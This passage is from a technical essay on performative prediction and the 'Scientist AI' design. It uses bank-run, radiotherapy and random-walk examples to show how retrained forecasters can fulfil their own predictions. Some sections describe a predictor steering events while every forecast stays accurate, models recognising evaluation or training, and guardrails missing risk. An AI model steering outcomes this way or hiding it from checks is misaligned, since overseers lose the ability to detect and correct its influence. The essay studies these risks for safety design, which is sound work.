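This matters for the guardrail, the check that decides whether an answer is safe to release. Bengio and colleagues define the risk of releasing an answer as the resulting increase in the log-odds of some harm H, compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the increase is

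logit Q(H | do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | do(Q̃ = noprediction)),

with negative values counted as zero. The second term is exactly what the 500 records cannot supply. Let H be a run on one of the fragile banks, let q be 0.8, and suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by 1 or more.

| Predictor | Chance of a run with no forecast | Increase in log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
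|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, equal prior weights | 0.55 | 1.19 | Withhold |
| Network that settled on World A | 0.80 | 0 | Release |
| Network that settled on World B | 0.30 | 2.23 | Withhold |

If World B is real, the network that converged on World A will release a forecast that causes runs, and the guardrail will detect no risk. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with harms much larger than one bank run, which would take many such errors, but each decision uses the same calculation. They also require training to give enough weight to such questions. That should bring the network closer to 0.55, but it adds no evidence about which world is real.

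### Questions that assume nobody sees the answer

A question can exclude a forecast's influence on the event it predicts by assuming that the forecast has none. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a user could ask how likely an event is, assuming the system's output is deleted immediately. The assumption doesn't have to be true, but it must not contradict the information the system has.

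The first Predictor is well placed to answer such questions, since every record it trained on comes from a world without its answers. Later Predictors have less relevant evidence. Suppose people have seen every answer released since deployment, and the Predictor initially considered every rate of unseen answers equally likely. By a standard Bayesian formula, after n answers the chance that the next one goes unseen is 1/(n + 2). That is about 0.2 percent after 500 answers and one in a million after a million. There are also no recent cases that show what happens when nobody sees an answer. The pre-deployment records are still in the dataset, but they get older each year, and none covers types of bank accounts or payment apps that appeared later.

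An assumption this unlikely also carries information of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a financial emergency is under way on 1 percent of days. On an ordinary day, the chance that nobody sees the supervisor's forecast is one in a thousand, because the website rarely fails. In an emergency it is one in ten, because the supervisor may suspend publication to prevent panic. The probability of an emergency, given that nobody saw the forecast, is

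(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50.

The user wanted to remove the forecast's influence but has instead asked about a day with a 50 percent chance of a financial emergency. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more alarming version of this problem. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictive model, so a model given the premise that they ignored it might infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control.

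Asking the question as an intervention, do(Q̃ = noprediction), avoids this inference, and the chance of an emergency stays at 1 percent. But the Predictor still has to learn what depositors do without a forecast, so the problem of Worlds A and B returns. It also has to distinguish the two kinds of question, even though its recent data contain no examples of either.

If the assumption contradicts the data outright, the question has no correct answer. A conditional probability is a ratio,

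P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x),

and when P(x) is zero the ratio is 0/0. Suppose the dataset states as a fact that every answer the system gave last year appeared on a public website, and a user asks about a run on the assumption that one of those answers never appeared anywhere. Any number would then satisfy the training objective. The network would still return one, since its design has it give a probability between 0 and 1 for every query. Bengio and colleagues regard this freedom as a safety problem, because a hidden process inside the network could use it to choose answers that influence events.

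They propose a guardrail that rejects queries whose premise is impossible or falls below some small probability. The more consistently developers release answers, the less probable it becomes that one goes unseen. A fixed cutoff might therefore eventually reject questions about unseen answers, which were meant to keep the system's influence out of its forecasts.

Other AI systems add to the problem. Even if nobody reads the supervisor's forecast, a similar one from a rival service will still frighten depositors. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it would probably be necessary to assume a world with no powerful AI systems at all. As such systems spread, recent records will support that assumption less and less too.

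### What networks infer about themselves

A Predictor can learn the influence of earlier answers without any information about itself. If the records omit those answers, its estimates absorb their effect. If the records include them, the network can treat them like any other input, such as a credit rating. But when a query doesn't mention whether anyone will see the answer, the network could allow for its own influence only by inferring that a system like itself exists, that people read its answers, and that the current answer is one of them. Few documents would state all of this in one place.

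Language models can combine scattered evidence of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether they can infer a fact that no single training document states, and use it without worked examples or written reasoning. In one of its five tasks, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and those trained only on pairs (x, f(x)) could define f and compute its inverse.

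Bengio and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) as evidence that models can recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour in response. They also cite Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues' *Language models recognize dropout and gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) as a sign that models may be able to detect training. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, is a common training technique.

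None of this shows that a Scientist AI would learn that its answers influence events. The experiments used language models, which learn to continue text, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether statements are true from data that separate facts from claims. The hidden facts in *Connecting the Dots* concerned a city, a coin and some functions, not the model itself. Detecting an evaluation is also different from knowing how one's answers affect the people who read them. A model can estimate a coin's bias, which is a frequency, by combining enough flips, but a forecast's effect on depositors is a causal fact that could not be learned by combining records like those in the example of the 500 banks, however many there were. A network could learn from those records that it made the forecasts and that runs follow high ones, and still be wrong about whether the forecasts cause the runs.

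The results do cast doubt on one precaution that Bengio and colleagues suggest, which is to leave any reference to the AI out of a query so that a hidden agent inside the network would have less information about its situation. *Connecting the Dots* began from a similar question, whether a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its training data. In its test cases, models recovered facts that no document stated. If newspapers, meeting minutes and bank reports all mention the supervisor's forecasts, deleting the forecasts from the data may not prevent a later Predictor from inferring what they were.

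## What repeated retraining settles on

Developers will retrain a Predictor many times. In the simplest version of this cycle, they ignore causes and fit a model to the latest outcomes, release it, collect the outcomes that follow and fit again. A Scientist AI would also keep its old data and weigh causal theories. But researchers have worked out what the simple cycle leads to, and retraining would affect a Predictor in much the same way if it mistook its own influence for a fact about banks.

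### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

The mathematics comes from *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. The paper describes people's reactions with a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that would follow its deployment. In the bank example, the model is a single published number, q, and the distribution map is the curve f, since f(q) is the chance of a run once depositors have read q.

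A model is performatively stable when no other model would fit the data from its deployment better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Squared loss is the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. Under this loss, the best single forecast for a batch of similar banks is the share that suffered runs, so q is stable exactly when f(q) = q. The stable forecasts are therefore the three self-consistent ones, 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941.

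A model is performatively optimal when its loss after deployment is the lowest that any model could achieve after its own deployment. For a published forecast q, the expected squared loss is

f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (f(q) − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable runs are, and it is largest when a run has a 50% chance of happening. The second is the forecast's error. A forecast can therefore score well by being correct or by making the outcome easier to predict.

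| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.056 |
| 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.049 |

The loss on the curve is lowest at a forecast of about 1.4 percent, although the true chance of a run is then 5.1 percent. Understating the danger keeps depositors a little calmer, which makes the outcome more predictable and lowers the loss by more than the forecast's error raises it. A forecast of 98.6 percent achieves the same loss by overstating the danger.

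Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is its natural bias, ½ + θ is the model's prediction, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 64.3 percent heads, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 75 percent when the true probability is 67.5 percent, but its loss is slightly lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230.

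Stability is also much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. A developer can deploy one model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how people would react to every other model.

### Thirteen rounds on the bank-run curve

Retraining on the latest outcomes makes each new forecast equal to f of the last one. Starting forecasts on opposite sides of one half lead to opposite ends of the curve.

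| Round | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.379 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| 7 | 0.176 | 0.824 |
| 9 | 0.088 | 0.912 |
| 11 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| 13 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

Near a fixed point, the curve is almost a straight line, so each round multiplies the distance from that point by roughly the slope there. The slope at q is 5.4q(1 − q), which is 1.35 at the middle fixed point, one half, and 0.30 at the outer two, 0.059 and 0.941. A forecast that starts 0.05 away from one half is about 0.067 away after one round, and the distance keeps growing. Near either outer point, each round removes about 70 percent of the remaining distance.

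The forecast 0.5 is still performatively stable, because a supervisor who published exactly 0.5 would, given enough banks, see runs at half of them and have no reason to change the forecast. But with only a hundred banks and a true chance of one half, the number of runs typically differs from 50 by about five. Two supervisors with identical banks could therefore record 45 and 55 runs by chance, retrain on those figures, and end up with run rates of 6 and 94 percent.

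### When retraining must converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the slope rule for models with many parameters, under three conditions.

Sensitivity limits how strongly people react to a change in the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the data that follow their deployment may differ by at most εd. The paper measures this difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness requires that moving a data point by one unit change the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, by at most β. Strong convexity requires the loss to curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so each dataset has a single best model, and a small change in the gradient moves that model only slightly.

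Together, these conditions limit what one round can do. Changing the deployed model by d shifts the data by at most εd, the gradient by at most βεd, and the retrained model by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If

ε < γ/β,

the factor is below 1. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

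For squared loss and a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition requires the steepest slope of f to be less than 1. The bank-run curve's steepest slope is 1.35, so it fails the condition, as any curve with three stable points must. The condition holds for forecasts below about 0.245, and a supervisor who starts in that range will always end at 0.059.

Removing more than 99 percent of the gap takes four rounds with a factor of 0.3 and 459 rounds with a factor of 0.99. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same quantity determines whether a model can give valid uncertainty ranges once retraining has settled.

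Dropping any one condition can prevent convergence. In the paper's example without strong convexity, the loss is linear in the parameter, so the best parameter always lies at one end of its range, −1 or 1. The outcome is a small multiple of the deployed parameter. Deploying either value makes the other the best fit, so retraining alternates between them however weak the reaction is. Abrupt reactions can also prevent convergence. If the authorities rescue a bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, as in the earlier example, the retrained forecasts alternate between 0.1 and 0.6.

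A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an inference network. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that requires strong convexity only in the predictions. Squared loss meets that requirement no matter what network produces the predictions. This version still assumes that training finds the best function in a convex set, which real training doesn't guarantee.

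Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. This bound keeps them close when ε is small. On the bank-run curve, however, the bound is 1.35, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which εβ/γ lies between one half and 1, so retraining converges, but to the model with the highest loss after deployment.

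### A forecast that defeats itself

Bank managers read forecasts too. If a high one makes them raise cash and a low one makes them careless, the curve slopes downwards. For forecasts near one half, let the true chance of a run be

f(q) = 1.1 − 1.2q.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and the slope of the response is −1.2. Each round of retraining moves the forecast to the other side of 0.5 and a fifth further away. Starting from 0.45, the forecasts are 0.56, 0.428, 0.586, 0.396 and 0.624. The response can't be linear for every forecast, because it would give probabilities below 0 and above 1. If it is capped at those limits, the forecasts eventually alternate between 0 and 1, with the event always happening when the forecast is 0 and never happening when it is 1.

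Keeping the old data prevents this. Let developers give the new outcomes the same total weight as everything collected earlier. The old data average q, since that is where the current forecast came from, so the next forecast is

½q + ½(1.1 − 1.2q) = 0.55 − 0.1q.

The slope is now −0.1. Starting from 0.45, the forecasts are 0.505, 0.4995 and 0.50005.

Khorsandi and colleagues study a related method that averages only the last two batches of data. It also works here, but more slowly, shrinking the swings by about 23 percent a round. In their general theorem, averaging two batches raises the permitted strength of feedback by about 15 percent. They also prove that, under the original theorem's assumptions, for some problems no weighting of past batches can cut the factor εβ/γ by more than half. In experiments with credit data, where applicants altered their details in response to the model, using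 two batches instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by each early deployment. Adding more batches brought diminishing gains.

Averaging doesn't remove a bad stable point, since the method has the same stable points as ordinary retraining. It also doesn't stop self-reinforcing forecasts from moving apart. With equal weights, the slope at the middle of the bank-run curve falls from 1.35 to 1.175, which is still above 1.

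### Datasets that only grow

A Scientist AI's dataset would keep its old records, so each new batch would make up a smaller share of the total. If all batches are the same size, the nth has a weight of 1/n. Near a fixed point where the curve has slope s, adding that batch multiplies the gap by

1 − (1 − s)/n.

For the self-defeating bank managers this is 1 − 2.2/n, and the forecasts converge. At the middle of the original curve it is 1 + 0.35/n, which stays above 1 but gets closer to it every round. A forecast that starts at 0.45 still drifts away from one half, but after thirteen rounds it has reached only 0.396, compared with 0.059 when developers use only the latest batch. It would take several thousand rounds to fall below 0.1.

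In the thirteenth round the forecast changes by only 0.002, but it is still too high, because a published forecast of 0.396 leads to runs at only 36 percent of banks. A developer who compared only successive versions might conclude that retraining had settled. Comparing the forecast with the newest outcomes would reveal the gap.

The example assumes that the Predictor gives all records equal weight, but a Scientist AI probably wouldn't. Its records are dated, so if it had a theory that depositors have grown calmer over the years, it would rely more on recent records, which would speed up the drift. But similar banks also get different forecasts in successive rounds, which doesn't happen within a single round of consistent publishing. If nothing else changed between rounds, a Predictor could compare them to estimate how depositors react to forecasts.

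Hardt shows that in a linear model, it takes little data to work out where retraining will settle. Let s be the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and let each unit of prediction add β to the outcome. For example, a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video and promotes it accordingly. Suppose three successive versions predict 0, 2 and 3 minutes. The first prediction was 0 and added nothing to the outcome, so s is 2. The second change is half the first, so β is 0.5. Retraining will therefore settle at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes, and the developer can publish that prediction without running the remaining rounds.

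This calculation depends on the video's appeal, s, staying constant. If s had risen from 2 to 2.5 before the last round, the versions would have predicted 0, 2 and 3.5 minutes. The calculation would then give β = 0.75 and a stable prediction of 8 minutes instead of the correct 5.

### When the world changes as well

Lee and Zrnic allow for changes that the model did not cause. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a distribution that may change over time but that the model does not affect. The rest responds to the model as before. This loosens the convergence condition to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), because only part of the data responds to the model. On the bank-run curve, α must be at least about 26 percent to bring the steepest slope down to 1.

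For instance, suppose 30 percent of the banks in every batch have depositors who never see a forecast, and 30 percent of those banks have runs. Then there is only one stable forecast, about 0.178, instead of three, and retraining reaches it whether it starts above or below one half. That forecast matches the average rate of runs but is wrong for both groups, since 12.5 percent of the banks whose depositors read it have runs, compared with 30 percent of the others. To do better, a Predictor would need to know which group each bank belongs to.

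Feedback also magnifies outside changes. If higher interest rates raise the run rate at the unaffected banks by 20 points, from 30 to 50 percent, the stable forecast rises by 32 points, from 0.178 to 0.5. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a multiple of the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow changes but may lag badly behind fast, unpredictable ones.

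Hardt considers the case where a model has a large influence on the outcome it predicts. Repeated retraining then tends to converge on the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. If a click depends 90 percent on how the platform ranks an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, the predictions settle on quality, because any initial error shrinks by a tenth each round while quality contributes again. When β, the strength of the model's influence, exceeds 1, predictions grow without limit, but adding a penalty δ for large predictions restores convergence as long as β stays below 1 + δ.

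This is encouraging for a platform that only needs to rank videos in the right order, but it is less useful for a Scientist AI. The penalty biases predictions downward, and correcting them requires knowing β. The order can also be wrong if people react to some items more than others. A video with s = 2 and β = 0.2 settles at 2.5 minutes, while one with s = 1 and β = 0.7 settles at about 3.3, so the second ranks higher despite having less appeal of its own. Finally, Hardt's response rule is linear, or becomes linear after a change of scale, so it has at most one stable point for a given β other than 1, and the theory doesn't cover the bank-run curve, which has three.

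These results also assume that the records represent the people the model will be used on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on cases with known outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) covers predictions that affect a sample and the wider population differently. In the paper's worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. For example, an app might look accurate because its existing users follow its advice, while new users react against it.

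### An accurate model that costs lives

In medicine, a forecast often matters because doctors use it to decide whom to treat. Doctors sometimes withdraw life-saving care from a patient with a high predicted risk of death, and Fybish and Susnjak cite this as an example of a prediction that can cause the death it forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual measures of accuracy can miss such harm.

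Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for patients with a good chance of surviving six months. A model trained on past records predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

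An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens to the model's accuracy. There are 100 patients of each kind, and everyone received radiotherapy before the model was introduced.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% |

With everyone treated, 100 of the 200 patients survive. If the hospital treats only patients with a forecast above 50 percent, 80 survive, but the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates, which makes the patients easier to rank.

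In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. But when doctors treat the patients at highest risk of, say, a heart attack, a rise in AUC means that the model did harm if they previously treated nobody, and good if they previously treated everybody. These rules come from a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and a uniform earlier policy, but they show that a change in AUC alone can't establish whether a model helped or harmed patients.

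A useful model can look inaccurate when people act on its warnings and prevent what it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors treat these patients in time, the model appears to have exaggerated the risk, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off.

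### Updating a score that doctors already use

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse what happens when analysts repeatedly replace such a score. Each score uses facts about a patient recorded before any treatment. Doctors act on the score, and analysts then fit the next one to those same facts and the later outcome. For example, if doctors take patients off a drug that the first score flags as dangerous, the next score underestimates the drug's danger, because the pre-treatment facts still list those patients as taking it.

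In this model, higher scores lead to more treatment, which lowers risk, so the response curve slopes downwards everywhere and has exactly one fixed point. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the fixed point. The hospital in the earlier example is an abrupt version of this, because it called patients only when their estimated risk was above 30 percent. Its estimates would alternate between 40 and 20 percent for as long as it kept retraining on the latest records.

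If doctors respond less strongly to the scores, successive scores can converge on one that correctly predicts a patient's risk after the treatment it prompts. Liley and colleagues show that this generally isn't the score that prevents the most bad outcomes for a given budget. They also find that a better-fitting method can produce a score that performs worse in use, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. Earlier data could reveal the oscillation, but analysts would still need to determine whether an old score was inaccurate because patients had changed or because doctors had acted on it.

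Health services already face this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish risk score called SPARRA. General practitioners could see the third version while its developers were preparing the fourth, and the paper lists the resulting feedback loop among the practical difficulties of updating. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on outcomes a tool has improved may remove the signals that made it useful.

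### Good calibration and harmless forecasts

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 40 percent of the patients given a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model loses its calibration after deployment, and anyone who compares its forecasts with outcomes will notice, because it still forecasts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20 percent of them now survive.

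Retraining removes it. The new model correctly forecasts 20 percent for fast-growing tumours and 60 percent for slow-growing ones. The hospital's threshold leads to the same treatment decisions, and 20 more patients die than before there was a model. Further retraining changes nothing. A doctor may even find withholding treatment more reasonable at a forecast of 20 percent than at 40 percent.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about a single model that is never retrained. If it is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only where treatment makes no difference. Such a model is harmless in their setting but useless for choosing treatments. To pass this test, the original model has to fit data from before and after its release, whereas a retrained model has to fit only the newer data. Even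 the stricter test can miss harm if something else changes at the same time. For example, if better nursing raised survival without radiotherapy from 20 to 40 percent, the original model would be calibrated again, even though these patients were still missing a treatment that could help them.

Outcome records would falsely reassure a Scientist AI's developers in the same way. A Predictor whose forecasts had settled at 0.941 would be perfectly calibrated, but calibration only compares a forecast with what happened after its release. It doesn't measure how many of the failed banks would have survived if the supervisor had published a different number or none at all.

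## What the Scientist AI design says about later datasets

If accurate forecasts can hide the harm they cause, the safety of a retrained Scientist AI depends heavily on which records enter the next dataset and how training uses them. The design papers describe a single training run in detail but contain much less about a series of runs.

### A static dataset that keeps growing

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the training data in two ways, a few pages apart.

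| Subject of the passage | What it says about the data |
|---|---|
| Preventing hidden agency | The system learns from a static dataset and "has no feedback loop with the outside world" |
| Scientific research | Experiments produce "new observations that augment the data set, and the cycle repeats" |

The first passage contrasts a Scientist AI with a reinforcement-learning agent, which earns reward by changing its surroundings. A Scientist AI can lower its training loss only by changing its own parameters, because its data are static during training. The second passage covers several training runs, and people act on the system's outputs between runs. The two passages are compatible if "static" applies to each run separately. A remark about automated tuning supports this reading, since it says that "each instance's environment" would remain static. But the 2025 paper never explains whether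 the feedback loop remains absent when the cycle of training and use repeats.

The research cycle could also give the system considerable influence over which data are collected. Bengio and colleagues propose a generator that suggests experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment that would succeed 90 percent of the time under one theory and 10 percent under the other yields 0.53 bits of information on average. If the success rates are 60 and 50 percent, it yields only 0.007 bits, so the generator would strongly favour the first experiment. People would carry out the experiments, and a guardrail would screen out dangerous ones. The system would treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about, to discourage it from tampering with its sources of information.

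In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed a more restrictive approach. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, their Scientist AI averages over both and does not seek an experiment to distinguish them. People would then decide what new data to collect, though the system's earlier answers might still influence their decisions.

### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

Under Requirement 3.28 in the 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor must learn to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a given number, q. The requirement also bars any training signal from passing back through a released answer to the Predictor when training simulates that answer's effects.

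The bank-run curve shows why the second part matters. If q is the published forecast and f(q) the true chance of a run, the slope of the expected squared loss is

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q).

The first term comes from the forecast's error, and the second comes from the forecast's effect on what depositors do. At the self-consistent forecast of 0.059, the first term is zero and the second is about 0.26, so ordinary training would lower the forecast to the performatively optimal 0.014, where the terms cancel. Requirement 3.28 removes the second term, so training no longer moves the forecast away from 0.059.

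Programmers call this kind of cut a stop-gradient. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses training setups whose only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts or forecasts close to them. The paper adds that such a system could be safer if its only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe. The bank-run curve meets neither condition, since training can end at 0.941 as easily as at 0.059.

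A Scientist AI's training target avoids this ambiguity. The Predictor estimates f(q) for many values of q, each set from outside, and never has to find a q for which f(q) = q. It would therefore learn the whole curve, and the choice between 0.059 and 0.941 would arise only when the Scaffold decides what to publish.

Requirement 3.36 covers the rest of the training process: the objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of its released answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the World Cup. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the forecast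 come true.

In the bank example, developers may penalise a Predictor for misjudging how many depositors would withdraw their money after reading a forecast of 0.8, but not because publishing 0.8 would empty the bank. The Scaffold is responsible for preventing the withdrawals. Developers also must not release several checkpoints and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best.

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such an objective:

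J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past stands for the Predictor's beliefs about the data and their causes, and Q_future for its predictions about what comes later. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the beliefs about the past as constants when it adjusts predictions about the future.

The right answer for a fragile bank without a forecast was 0.55, given equal weights on World A, where forecasts don't affect depositors, and World B, where they do. Suppose a partly trained network outputs 0.8. Without the stop-gradient, training could remove the inconsistency by lowering the answer or by shifting weight to World A, even though no record supports that shift. The stop-gradient lets training change only the answer. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

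### Swapping futures that the past cannot tell apart

The formal definition uses symmetry. Imagine listing every possible world, then pairing each one with another that has exactly the same past but a different future. A permitted shuffle, σ, must leave the prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when σ transforms both the context and the statement:

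Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A training process is consequence-invariant if it updates a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart in the same way. Rewarding a Predictor for bringing about particular outcomes would break this invariance, because the reward would favour one of two equally accurate Predictors, and swapping the outcomes would make it favour the other.

The exact posterior always passes the test, since a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the dataset. A Predictor that gives the same answer to every question also passes, so the definition doesn't guarantee accuracy, though it does rule out some kinds of steering.

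Bengio and colleagues use a random walk as an example. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the released forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of a step to the right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

A Predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker. Suppose it forecasts a 3/4 chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is below 5, and a 1/4 chance whenever it is above. The marker will reach 5 after ten steps on average and then stay near it. Every forecast on the way was correct, so an accuracy check would not detect the steering.

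The steering Predictor fails the symmetry test. A mirror image of this world swaps left and right and replaces each forecast q with 1 − q. A Predictor is invariant only if its forecasts of a step to the right at positions 3 and −3 add up to 1. The steering Predictor forecasts 3/4 at both, which adds up to 3/2.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. A Predictor that pulls the marker towards 0 forecasts 1/4 at position 3 and 3/4 at −3, and it passes because these add up to 1. More generally, the protection is only as strong as the supply of suitable symmetries, and a query must be able to describe the swapped events. The paper doesn't analyse how often this is the case. The example also assumes that the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely.

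A second example closes the loophole at 0 by putting the marker on a ring and moving it to a random position after deployment. All positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant Predictor can't favour any of them.

The bank example is less symmetric. A real bank run leads to insurance payouts and job losses, and a calm year doesn't, so the two can't be swapped without changing the rest of the world. They are mirror images only on the invented curve, where f(1 − q) = 1 − f(q). Other shuffles always exist, since any permutation of future random noise qualifies, but most would probably turn a bank run into an event too convoluted for anyone to ask about. The definition may therefore do little to stop a Predictor from favouring 0.941 over 0.059.

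### The rule for the next dataset

The consequences of a released answer can affect a later training run only through the enlarged dataset, Dₙ′, and Bengio and colleagues allow them there "only as ordinary contextualized observations". A bank run would be recorded as a measured fact, and the supervisor's forecast as a claim with a source and a date. Such records could therefore also be a basis for exposure tags. Neither record would include a score for the Predictor that made the forecast.

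The paper doesn't work out what this rule implies for a chain of runs, so this paragraph infers it from the paper's definitions. The definitions exclude any causal theory in which the current Predictor's released answers cause a record in its own training data. Each released answer carries the number of the dataset behind it, so the exclusion covers Q̃ₙ during the first run and Q̃ₙ′ during the second. Q̃ₙ is not excluded during the second run, so the new Predictor may conclude that its predecessor's forecasts caused some of the new records, as it should if those forecasts frightened depositors.

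This changes what counts as the past, and every permitted shuffle leaves the past alone.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts released by the first Predictor | Future | Past, if they could have caused a record |
| Recorded bank runs that followed them | Future | Past |
| Forecasts released by the second Predictor | Not yet relevant | Future |

For the hundred similar banks, a forecast of 0.8 leads to a second dataset with 86 runs, and a forecast of 0.059 leads to one with about six. Each dataset has its own posterior, which is consequence-invariant because it is computed with that dataset's records held fixed. The definition doesn't compare the two posteriors or cover how the first Predictor's answers determined which dataset the developers received.

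The random walk shows the same gap more clearly. Suppose the marker has drifted to 5 by chance when the developers retrain. The new dataset records its path, so a mirror image may reverse only the later steps, and the forecasts must balance around 5 instead of 0. A Predictor that returns the marker to 5 whenever it strays would have failed the original test but passes the new one, while a Predictor that steers it back to 0 now fails. Recording the marker's position on the ring has a similar effect, and only another random move after the next release would make all positions interchangeable again.

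According to the paper's introduction, deployment outcomes must not "shape the selection of future Predictors", which seems stricter than the rule for later data. If 86 bank runs enter the next dataset, they will affect which Predictor training produces. The statement is consistent with the rule only if "selection" means ranking candidates by how their released answers turned out, and doesn't include learning from the outcomes as evidence.

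Even that distinction is less clear after one round. Bengio and colleagues let developers choose checkpoints by how well they fit the fixed dataset. In the second run, that dataset includes outcomes the first Predictor influenced, so a choice that follows the rule still depends on those outcomes. Whether this can reward influence over events is a separate question.

The paper's main safety theorem also concerns a single training run. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers, after passing through the guardrail, would still raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set threshold. If the bound were one in 10,000 and the theorem's premises held in each of 50 runs, the chance of getting at least one dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.5 percent.

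Retraining could weaken those premises. The theorem measures harm using the posterior, so if the second posterior wrongly favoured World A, forecasts that cause bank runs would count as harmless. The theorem also depends on how rare dangerous Predictors are when training begins, and the argument that they are very rare assumes a randomly initialised network. Developers who started from the previous Predictor to save computation would need a different argument.

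### The case for keeping affected records

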